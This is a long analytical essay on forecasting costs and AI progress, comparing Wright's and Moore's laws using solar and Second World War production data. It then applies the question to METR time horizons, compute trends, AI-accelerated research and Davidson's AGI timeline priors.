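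The $8 figure implies a slower fall in cost than the 12% yearly decline. Starting from the 2022 average of $97 across countries, cost would need to fall by only about 8.5% a year to reach $8 by 2050, while a fall of 12% a year would bring it below $3. A possible reason is that the forecasting method uses experience curves and assumes that solar deployment grows by 30% a year. With the exponent of 0.38 for modules, that growth would lower cost by about 9.5% a year. Because the assumed growth is constant, the forecast cost falls at a constant yearly rate, as in Moore's law, but that rate depends on the growth assumed.

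If deployment grew 30% a year, it would increase about 700-fold in 25 years. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore applied Wright's law to slower deployment as well, using scenarios from Way and colleagues in which solar and wind replace fossil fuels. Their median forecast for the cost of solar in 2050 was then $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour, about 1.5 to 1.9 times the $8 forecast. The choice of law made little difference for wind.

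Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the gap for solar small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. Under their fastest scenario, Way and colleagues' 95% range for solar in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40. Future production is also uncertain. Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast that solar will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050. Their median is about 85,000, similar to all the useful energy people use today. If cumulative production varied by the same factor of 16, Wright's law with an exponent of 0.38 would give costs that differed by a factor of nearly 3.

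Baumgärtner and Farmer also compared the laws using data from 42 countries. They fitted several models of the non-module costs of solar plants to five-year periods and tested them on later years. A version of Moore's law and two versions of Wright's law, one based on national deployment and the other on global deployment, forecast costs about equally well. The researchers expected this because deployment had grown exponentially both in individual countries and worldwide. Costs in the 42 countries moved together so closely that the data contained only about as much information as five independent records.

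Baumgärtner and Farmer regard the best forecasting method as an open question. Way and colleagues cite some evidence that technologies keep improving at the same rate after their markets are saturated, which would favour Moore's law. They still used Wright's law for their main forecasts, because it fits the intuition that more effort should produce more progress.

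## Whether experience itself lowers costs

The intuition that more effort should produce more progress is a causal claim, and an accurate forecast doesn't test it. Wright's law can forecast a product's cost accurately even if making the product does nothing to lower that cost, as long as cost and cumulative production keep the relationship they had in the past. A forecaster who expects past trends to continue doesn't need to know why the cost is falling, but a government that wants to make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them does, because its purchases raise production without changing anything else that was lowering the cost.

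Cost and production move together partly because people buy more when prices fall. What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives the example of a solar industry whose costs fall by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, such as advances in basic science. Each fall in price doubles sales, and cumulative output rises from 0.4 megawatts to 0.8, then 1.6. A plot of cost against cumulative output would fit a 20% learning rate perfectly, even though buying more would not lower costs.

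### A learning curve without learning

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, analysed this problem with a model that also allows for some real learning. Let c be the yearly rate at which cost falls and g the yearly growth of cumulative production, both as continuous rates:

c = h + rg

g = ec + z

Here h is the rate at which cost would fall without any experience, and r is the true experience exponent. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Demand also grows at rate z for other reasons, such as rising incomes. The model assumes that price equals cost and that production grows exponentially, so annual and cumulative production grow at the same rate.

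Substituting the second equation into the first gives c = h + r(ec + z), and therefore:

c = (h + rz) / (1 − re)

Putting this back into the second equation gives:

g = (eh + z) / (1 − re)

By Sahal's identity, a forecaster who fits Wright's law to this history will estimate an exponent of c/g:

fitted exponent = (h + rz) / (eh + z)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost, which falls by 5% a year for other reasons. Demand would grow by 5% a year at a constant price, and each 1% fall in price adds another 1%, so production grows by 10% a year. Fitting cost to cumulative production still gives an exponent of 0.5, which implies a learning rate of 29% (the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production). If the true exponent is 0.2 and the other assumptions stay the same, the fitted exponent is 0.6, and the apparent learning rate is 34% instead of the true 13%.

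The fitted exponent is correct only if h is zero, meaning that nothing except experience lowers the cost. If h is positive, the fitted exponent is always too high, at least when r × e is below 1. (Above 1, each price cut would raise sales enough to cause an even larger price cut, and the model would have no steady path.)

Finding a product whose buyers ignore the price does not solve the problem by itself. When e is zero, the fitted exponent is r + h/z. In the example without learning, this equals 1, which is even further from the true value of zero. The forecaster also has to separate the effect of experience from that of time, which is nearly impossible when production grows steadily.

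Random changes in cost can also create a false learning curve. In a 2012 simulation described by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, Thompson made cost depend only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next, and let sales respond to price. Regressions still showed an effect of experience, probably because a lasting fall in cost raises sales for several years, so cumulative production rises above its trend while cost is below its trend. Adding a time trend to the regression would not remove this false effect.

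Thompson argued that researchers had too little direct evidence for attributing Wright's relationship to organisational learning. Wright had offered three explanations for it. Only one was clearly about learning, and the other two could equally describe economies of scale.

### The war as a natural experiment

A better test would use a case where production changed for reasons unrelated to cost, and unevenly enough to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. American military production in the Second World War nearly met both conditions. The army grew from about 190,000 men in September 1939 to more than 1.4 million by the attack on Pearl Harbor, and defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942.

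Military needs largely determined what the government bought. In 1940, officials had 12 criteria for placing contracts, including price. By March 1942, they had three: speed of delivery, keeping the best facilities for the most difficult items, and choosing firms that needed the least additional machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month that September, and had cut output sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling, and plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes, they formed a nearly straight line. If economies of scale had been the only cause, hours per car would have risen when output dropped. The decline could still have been due to elapsed time rather than experience, so Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer needed to compare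 many products with different production histories.

Cost probably had some influence on orders. Efficient suppliers could expect more contracts, and the government may have preferred the cheaper of two similar airplanes. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer argue that these effects were limited because factories were working near full capacity and the forces needed many kinds of equipment at once. Their argument is more convincing for whole categories of equipment than for individual plants.

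### Three sets of wartime records

The researchers assembled 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit. Of these, 124 covered airplanes, 23 covered Ford products such as jeeps and tank engines, and 5 covered ships. They also collected two unit costs for each of 523 military products, one from early in the war and one from later. Greenwald had found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. Finally, they used ten monthly indices of contract prices for the War Department and its branches, covering January 1942 to August 1945.

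Factories had made many of these products, or similar ones, before the war. The *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021) estimates this earlier experience from the ratio of prewar to wartime output in each product category. Assuming steady growth before the records began would have given a poor estimate, because military production had collapsed after the First World War. American factories made 62,401 aircraft before the war and 296,429 during it, a ratio of 0.21. The appendix therefore assigns each aircraft model in the unit-cost data initial experience equal to 21% of its wartime output. The ratio was 1.99 for trucks and almost zero for radar.

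They made no such correction in their main analysis of labour hours. A plant that opened late would have made few airplanes, so the method would have credited it with little prior experience, even though it probably benefited most from what other plants had learned.

### What the regressions found

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer related monthly changes in cost to changes in experience:

change in log cost = −h − r × (change in log experience) + shock

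As in Nordhaus's model, h is the fall in cost that does not depend on experience, and r is the experience exponent. For each dataset, they estimated a single h and a single r for all products. The unit-cost data have only two observations per product, so for those data they compared the total changes between the two dates.

| Dataset | Average monthly fall in log cost | Exponent without a time trend | Exponent with a time trend | Monthly fall due to the trend | Trend's share of the fall |
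|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.066 | 0.253 | 0.217 | 0.022 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.008 | 0.098 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.008 | 0.189 | 0.106 | 0.004 | 54% |

In the data on labour hours, log experience grew by an average of 0.201 a month. Multiplying that by the exponent of 0.217 gives a monthly fall of 0.044 in log labour hours due to experience. The time trend adds 0.022, so experience accounts for two-thirds of the total fall of 0.066. Its share was 40% for unit costs and 46% for contract prices. In the published article (2022), the researchers conclude that experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions".

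When the model includes a time trend, the exponents imply learning rates of 14% for labour hours, 4% for unit costs and 7% for contract prices. Without the trend, the rates would have been 16%, 7% and 12%. A simple experience curve, which omits the trend, therefore exaggerated the effect of production even in wartime, though by much less than in Nordhaus's example.

Once the researchers accounted for time and experience, doubling a month's output changed cost by less than 1% in the main estimates. This is some evidence against economies of scale as the main explanation, at least for month-to-month changes in output.

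### How firm is the split?

The estimated split depends heavily on the method, even for labour hours, where the records are most detailed. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used the levels of cost and experience instead of their monthly changes, the exponent rose to 0.304 and the trend shrank to 0.004 a month, too small to distinguish from zero. The trend would then account for about 6% of the fall in labour hours. When they used the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, the exponent dropped to 0.109 and the trend's share rose to about 55%.

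They preferred monthly changes because they expected a change in experience to cause a change in cost, and because shocks to cost tended to persist. That choice is reasonable, but it means the one-third share for the trend is less certain than its standard error suggests.

Other changes mattered less. Some researchers think organisations forget, so old experience loses its value. The labour data fit best if 9% of experience is lost each month, which would leave about a third after a year. The trend's share would then rise from 33% to 46%. Errors in estimating prior experience could also change the split, but the researchers thought no plausible correction would raise the trend's share above about 70%.

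The contract prices provide the weakest evidence. The main estimate uses only seven series and excludes the Quartermaster Corps, which bought common goods such as clothing at rising prices. When the researchers allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original exponent of 0.106. Government negotiators also often used Wright's law when agreeing airplane prices, so some contract prices may have followed an experience curve partly because the negotiators expected them to.

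The researchers estimated separate exponents for the 118 labour series with at least ten observations. The exponents varied widely across products, partly because many of the records were short. Most changed little when the researchers added a time trend. But in Nordhaus's data, where production had often grown almost exponentially, adding a trend could change an exponent by more than a factor of ten.

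Because of this variation, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer advise governments to check whether a product's cost has fallen with experience before trying to lower it by buying the product. This check is better for ruling products out than for choosing them, because in Nordhaus's model outside progress makes the fitted exponent too high. A low exponent therefore suggests little learning, while a high one may reflect learning, outside progress or both.

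### New equipment and lower quality

Studies of individual wartime industries attribute less to experience. A draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) reports that 16 American shipyards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships to one standard design. The ships therefore seem like an ideal case for measuring how much of the rise in output per worker came from practice.

An earlier draft, from 1997, examined Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme. Output per worker rose as the yard added equipment and as the quality of its ships fell. Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. Equipment and quality, together with changes in technology and in how fully the yard used its capacity, accounted for virtually all of the gain. The published article (2001) concludes more cautiously that estimates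 of learning are sensitive to the data on equipment, and that some of the measured gains came from building lower-quality ships.

Thompson's findings are a particular problem for the data on labour hours. If a yard buys a machine that replaces ten workers, labour per ship falls immediately, but the machine costs money. Such purchases may partly explain why labour hours fell about eight times as fast as unit costs in the wartime records, although the labour data also contain a much larger proportion of airplanes, which improved unusually quickly.

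Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer measure the effect of anything that tended to grow with a product's own output, including research and new equipment, and don't claim to know how experience lowered costs. Thompson's results therefore contradict theirs only if the yards would have added the equipment without the orders. If the orders caused the investment, they did lower labour per ship, but workers may have learned little from building earlier ships. Another large order would then reduce labour per ship much less if it didn't lead to more investment.

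### Pressure to produce more

Mishina's study of the B-17 bomber more directly challenges the idea that cumulative production raises productivity. He found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped improving when Boeing cut production. Cumulative production was still rising, so under Wright's law labour hours per airframe should have kept falling, though more slowly. Mishina also accounted for equipment and rejected cumulative production as the source of the gains.

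Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer reply that Mishina's finding does not generalise to their data, and the M-20 armoured car is a clear counterexample. Their reply is strong for the average product, but it does not show that Mishina was wrong about the B-17. Products differ widely, so it is plausible that both results are right.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) suggests why a fall in output might stop improvement. It uses monthly records from 61 American plants that made 83 aircraft models. It measures productivity as output relative to both labour and capital, and adjusts for how intensively each plant used its capital, which makes it much harder to mistake new equipment for learning.

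Officials often gave orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest, so high productivity could lead to high output. But whether they bought more fighters or more bombers depended on military strategy. Ilzetzki therefore estimated changes in demand at each plant from how many aircraft of the same broad type all the other plants were making. In the average plant, a 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent.

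The gains were larger where plants had less room to expand. Plants that were already using their capacity heavily early in the war had 60% to 100% more productivity growth in the year after a rise in demand. A plant with idle machines can meet a large order by running them, while a plant at capacity has to find a better way to work. Managers at busy plants switched from nearly handmade production to production lines, sent more work to outside suppliers and tried to reduce absenteeism.

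Ilzetzki's results support the view that demand can lower costs, but they suggest that cumulative production is an incomplete measure of demand's effect. Suppose two plants have each made 1,000 airplanes and each receive an order for 500 more, but only one is already running at capacity. Wright's law, with the same exponent for both plants, forecasts the same fall in cost at each. Ilzetzki's results suggest that costs will fall more at the plant running at capacity.

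The exponent of 0.217 for labour hours may be too high. Most of the 152 labour series come from aircraft plants, and Ilzetzki found that standard learning regressions for such plants showed clear signs of reverse causation, with productivity rising before the extra output that was supposed to explain it. Using his own method, which was designed to avoid this problem, he still found that demand had a substantial effect on productivity.

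### What an even split would mean for a forecast

If experience and outside progress contribute equally to falling costs, the forecast lies between those of Moore's law and Wright's law. Suppose a product's cost falls by 12% a year, with 6 percentage points due to experience and 6 to outside progress. If experience starts growing twice as fast, its contribution doubles to 12 points, and cost falls by about 18% a year. If experience stops growing, cost falls by about 6% a year, all from outside progress. Moore's law forecasts a 12% annual fall in both cases, while Wright's law forecasts 24% in the first and no change in the second.

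The table shows how these differences add up over ten years, treating the percentages as continuous rates.

| Growth of experience | Cost after ten years, Moore's law | Even split | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Twice as fast | 30% | 17% | 9% |
| None | 30% | 55% | 100% |

With the shares from the three wartime datasets instead of an even split, cost would fall 17% to 20% a year if experience grew twice as fast, and 4% to 7% a year if it stopped growing.

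Both changes would require extreme shifts in production. If log experience had been growing by 0.2 a year, doubling that rate for ten years would require factories to make more than eight times as many units over the decade as they otherwise would. Experience stops growing only if production stops altogether, since even constant output adds to it.

For solar modules, an even split would cut the experience exponent from 0.38 to 0.19. A government that doubled cumulative production through extra purchases should then expect those purchases to lower the price by about 12%, rather than 23%. Such a programme might still be worthwhile, but it would cost more for each percentage point of price reduction.

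The wartime split is hard to apply to other products because experience's share depends on how fast experience grows, and it grew exceptionally fast during the war. In the unit-cost data, log experience rose by 0.074 a month, or about 0.89 a year. With an exponent of 0.055, that growth lowered log cost by about 0.05 a year, roughly as much as the time trend did. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer do consider the shares more comparable between datasets than the exponents, because costs fell at such different rates.

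For solar modules, log experience has grown by 0.318 a year. With the same exponent and trend, experience would lower log cost by only about 0.017 a year, around a quarter of the total fall. So the wartime estimates don't imply an even split, though one might still be right for solar modules, whose exponent could be much higher than that of the average wartime product.

### From a few years of war to decades of invention

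Wartime factories mostly produced large numbers of fixed designs. Engineers froze the main design of the B-17 after 134 of 6,981 airplanes, and later changes mainly accommodated new weapons. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer acknowledge that this limits how far their results apply, since many experience curves used in policy today cover a series of designs.

A few years is also too short to observe some of the benefits of production. Ilzetzki found that plants with large wartime output filed more patents in the following decade if they had been working near full capacity. Records that end in 1945 can't include savings from those inventions or from scientific discoveries that take years to reach a factory, so they could understate the long-run effects of both experience and outside progress.

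The wartime trend may also be a poor guide to outside progress in peacetime. It implies a fall in labour hours of about 23% a year, far faster than costs fall for most civilian products from all causes combined. The trend covers anything that improved productivity across all the products at once, possibly including new equipment and government research. Much of that was a response to the war, and there is no reason to expect it to continue at the same pace in peacetime.

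Research is especially hard to account for. Federal research grew rapidly during the war, but Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could not find monthly research spending for individual products. If that research lowered costs, their estimates for experience and time probably each include some of its effect. But much military research was meant to make weapons better rather than cheaper, and may have raised their unit costs.

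Incentives also differed. The government reimbursed many suppliers for their costs and later renegotiated contracts to limit profits, so manufacturers often had little to gain directly from cutting costs. Companies in a competitive market might make better use of what they learn, but they may not face the same pressure to increase output from a factory already at full capacity.

The wartime evidence is most useful for predicting what happens when a government orders much more of an existing product from factories that can keep refining how they make it. The wartime exponents are of little use for estimating how much extra production would help if further progress requires replacing that product with something fundamentally different, as better superconductors required new materials.

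## AI progress plotted against dates and against compute

AI companies rarely make the same product for long, so a count of units made is a poor measure of their experience. Forecasters who want an alternative to dates usually plot progress against compute, the amount of calculation used to develop AI models. Compute and the best-known measure of AI capability have both grown roughly exponentially since 2019. As with solar panels, a trend plotted against dates therefore fits the record about as well as one plotted against compute.

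### Measuring capability in human working time

The capability measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of the successful attempts. They run each model six times on every task, fit a curve relating its success rate to the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

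Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the pace has since increased. Using a larger set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon has reached about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

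Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's January set had 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, but researchers had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. However, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that lengthens the human time for every task by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate.

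Equal percentage growth in the time horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth between them may come from measuring progress by task length. The choice of measure can't explain why growth has stayed fast since then.

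Results also depend on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. A forecaster's choice of progress measure can matter more than the choice of what to plot it against.

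### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which growth in compute causes growth in the horizon. They start with two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute used to train a model. A measures the quality of the algorithms, and doubling it has the same effect as doubling C. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much algorithmic progress speeds up with extra experiments, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

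Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If experimental compute grows faster than this balance allows, algorithmic progress speeds up until the balance returns. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half the adjustment takes only months at recent growth rates.

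The first equation implies that the horizon's growth rate is the combined growth rate of training compute and algorithms, multiplied by γ. This is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of total research and training compute

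Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, if compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve 3.7-fold, and the combined effect is equivalent to about a 15-fold increase in training compute. The predicted growth in the horizon is 15 to the power of 0.454, or about 3.4-fold a year, close to the actual growth of about 3.3-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon grows 1.8-fold, and its doubling time rises from about 7 months to 14.

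The researchers infer that γ was constant because the horizon and compute had both grown at constant rates. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. As with Sahal's identity, however, the ratio would be constant whether or not compute caused the horizon to grow, so the causal claim comes from the equations.

Part of the model is an experience curve. If λ is 1, the second equation implies that A is proportional, in the long run, to cumulative experimental compute raised to the power 1/β. Algorithms then improve with cumulative experiments just as costs fall with cumulative production under Wright's law. Each new model, however, depends on the compute used to train it, not on a running total of training compute.

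The researchers tested whether γ is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ greatly in training compute, so comparing them gives better evidence of causation than charting successive releases. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, one slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within each combination of family and benchmark. Correcting for some models' inefficient balance of size and training data raised this to 95%.

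They don't consider the test decisive, because they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The test also leaves out the second equation. With λ/β at 0.95, algorithms account for almost half of the growth in the horizon, and comparing models with the same algorithms can't show whether experimental compute caused that half.

### The projected delays

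Whitfill and colleagues forecast the horizon using OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, as reported by The Information. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth would continue at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030. Under their forecast, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, whereas the calendar trend implies 2029. At 80% success, the forecast date is seven years later than the calendar trend implies.

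The delay is longer at 80% success because models still need more doublings when the slowdown begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, each remaining doubling takes an extra 7 months. Diminishing returns would make the delays longer still. When the researchers let γ fall as compute grew, which fit the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success rose from two years to seven.

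Growth since then has been faster than either forecast. Models reached a horizon of about a week by November 2026, and a month of work is only about two doublings longer. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach it around the middle of 2027, earlier than even the calendar trend's date of 2029. This doesn't refute the forecast of a slowdown, because OpenAI's projected compute growth had not yet slowed, but it does suggest that the old seven-month doubling time was already too long.

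### Could research labour replace compute?

The main assumption behind the delays is that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without needing more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their model stops applying if one begins.

They also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on both researchers and experimental compute, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33, and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so human hiring made little difference.

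AI systems could increase research labour much faster than hiring does. In this version of the model, if compute growth dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, effective research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. If compute stopped growing, labour would have to grow about 28-fold a year. It would need to keep growing at those rates because each improvement makes the next harder to find. The calculation assumes that extra labour can always substitute for missing experiments, which is doubtful if researchers run out of ways to test their ideas.

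The best evidence that AI is already adding this much labour comes from an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

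Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much research labour it would take to double the overall rate of AI progress. If algorithms and training compute had contributed equally to progress, and only algorithmic progress sped up, its rate would have to triple. If research labour and experimental compute are equally important to algorithmic progress, tripling that rate through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to about ten now that the easiest improvements are gone. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a 12-fold gain. These figures are at least large enough to matter in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

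The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and an estimate of 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but rejects that reading based on data from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the case.

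Even if training compute is ruled out as a cause of the acceleration, experimental compute could still be one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress through labour alone would take about 7.4 times as much labour, but if compute rises by the same factor as labour, tripling both is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

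He argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, without a measurement of its experimental compute. Data on how the company divides its compute could help settle the question, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report it.

Even if METR's estimate is right, the study shows progress speeding up while compute was available. It doesn't show that progress would continue at its old pace after a compute slowdown. AI assistance would keep the calendar trend constant only if it offset the loss of compute almost exactly. I expect it would more likely offset too much or too little, so the horizon would grow faster or slower than the trend.

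### Chips sold, training runs and research compute

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed, which might seem to offer a test of whether AI progress follows dates or compute. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

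Over the same period, the horizon started growing faster. Whitfill and colleagues found that the horizon of OpenAI's models and the company's compute had grown at nearly the same rate up to 2025. If the two had stayed in proportion, a tenfold yearly increase in the horizon would have required about a tenfold yearly increase in compute. Chip supply has grown much more slowly, so the simple version of their model, with compute as the only driver, fits badly unless the leading companies' research compute has grown far faster than chip supply.

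AI progress could have kept its pace for a while after growth in chip sales slowed, because chip sales are a poor measure of any one company's research. Companies also use chips to serve customers, and one company can increase its share of the total. Installed capacity also responds gradually to a slowdown in sales growth. If sales had long grown sixfold a year and then began growing 2.5-fold, total installed capacity would still grow 3.9-fold in the first year, 2.9-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third. Companies then need more time to install the chips and train models on them.

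The compute available to train one model depends more on the largest sites than on total chip sales. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre by computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, somewhat faster than chip sales. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. Neither figure measures training compute directly, because companies can train for longer at the same site or combine several sites.

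The model depends on research compute, which is the hardest quantity to observe. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training uses only a tenth of OpenAI's total research and training compute. With that split, the company could quadruple its training compute without buying any chips, by cutting experiments from 90% of the total to 60%. Training compute would then rise even as algorithmic progress began to slow.

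Companies can also change how they train models. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, predicted that the horizon's rapid growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for successful attempts) made up a sizable share of compute spending. In November 2026 the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year, but more than a year of the predicted period remained.

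The chip slowdown is therefore weak evidence against a fixed link between compute and capability, and it doesn't support a fixed calendar rate either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about an hour in early 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best models to about 8 hours by November 2026, not the roughly 40 hours of a working week. A better test would compare companies whose research compute grew at different rates over the same years, much as the wartime study compared products. It would have to account for companies copying each other's ideas, which would hide some of the effect of compute.

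### An experience curve for AI services

The closest AI equivalent of Wright's law would relate the cost of running a model to the total use of companies' models to date. Providers usually measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. No one appears to have published a fit of cost per token against cumulative tokens served, which would require companies to disclose both figures over several years. Prices would be an imperfect substitute for cost here too.

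A token is also not a standard unit the way a watt is. A newer model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens, or solve problems that an older one couldn't solve at any price. Researchers could instead track the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, but they would still have to decide whether tokens from other models and companies count as experience.

Steady growth would make such a curve as ambiguous as the one for solar panels. Suppose, for illustration, that cumulative tokens grow tenfold each year and the cost per token falls by 90% each year. Wright's law then fits with an exponent of 1, whatever caused the decline in cost.

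But with growth that fast, a slowdown would separate the two forecasts unusually quickly. In this example, the latest year accounts for 90% of all tokens ever served. If usage then stays level for a year, the cumulative total grows only 1.9-fold. Cost would fall 47% that year under Wright's law, but still 90% under Moore's law. The forecasts would differ by a factor of five after one year, whereas the solar forecasts would take about ten years of level output to differ by a factor of two.

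## Choosing the unit for a prior on when AGI arrives

Forecasters get a new measurement of prices and time horizons every year or so. AGI is a single event that, on most definitions, has not happened yet, so they have only a record of failures. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) built a prior from those failures and calculated it for calendar years, researcher-years and compute. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do. His prior is meant for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much work goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI.

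### Counting failed trials

Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(M + 2) chance of success after M trials that have all failed. The field of AI dates from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so if each year counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. However, it would also have given a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is far too high for such an ambitious project.

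Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, p. In his model, every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what it is. The forecaster starts with a range of possible values that average p, and each failure makes the low values more likely. A second number, v, controls how quickly the estimate falls:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (1/p + M/v)

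Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes, as if the forecaster had seen v successes before the first real trial. Suppose p is 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance of success falls to 1/200 if v is 1, 1/110 if v is 10, and 1/1,100 if v is 0.1. Davidson thought the last two results unreasonable and used a v of 1 for most of his calculations.

With v at 1, the chance that the next trial fails is (1/p + M − 1) / (1/p + M). To find the chance that N trials in a row all fail, we multiply N such fractions, and nearly everything cancels. That leaves:

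chance of success within the next N trials = N / (1/p + M + N − 1)

For calendar years, Davidson's central value of p is 1/300. Given 64 years without AGI by 2020, the chance that it arrives in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

The forecaster also has to choose when to start counting. Starting in 2000, when a computer as powerful as the brain first became roughly affordable, raises the result only to 4.8%. Davidson also tried starting in 5000 BC. Because technology advanced slowly for most of the time since then, he weighted each year by its technological progress. The years before 1956 then amounted to only 139 modern ones, and the result was 3.1%. The start date matters more when p is high, because each failure is then more informative.

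### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The value of p affects the result more than anything else in the model. Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with four other kinds of achievement.

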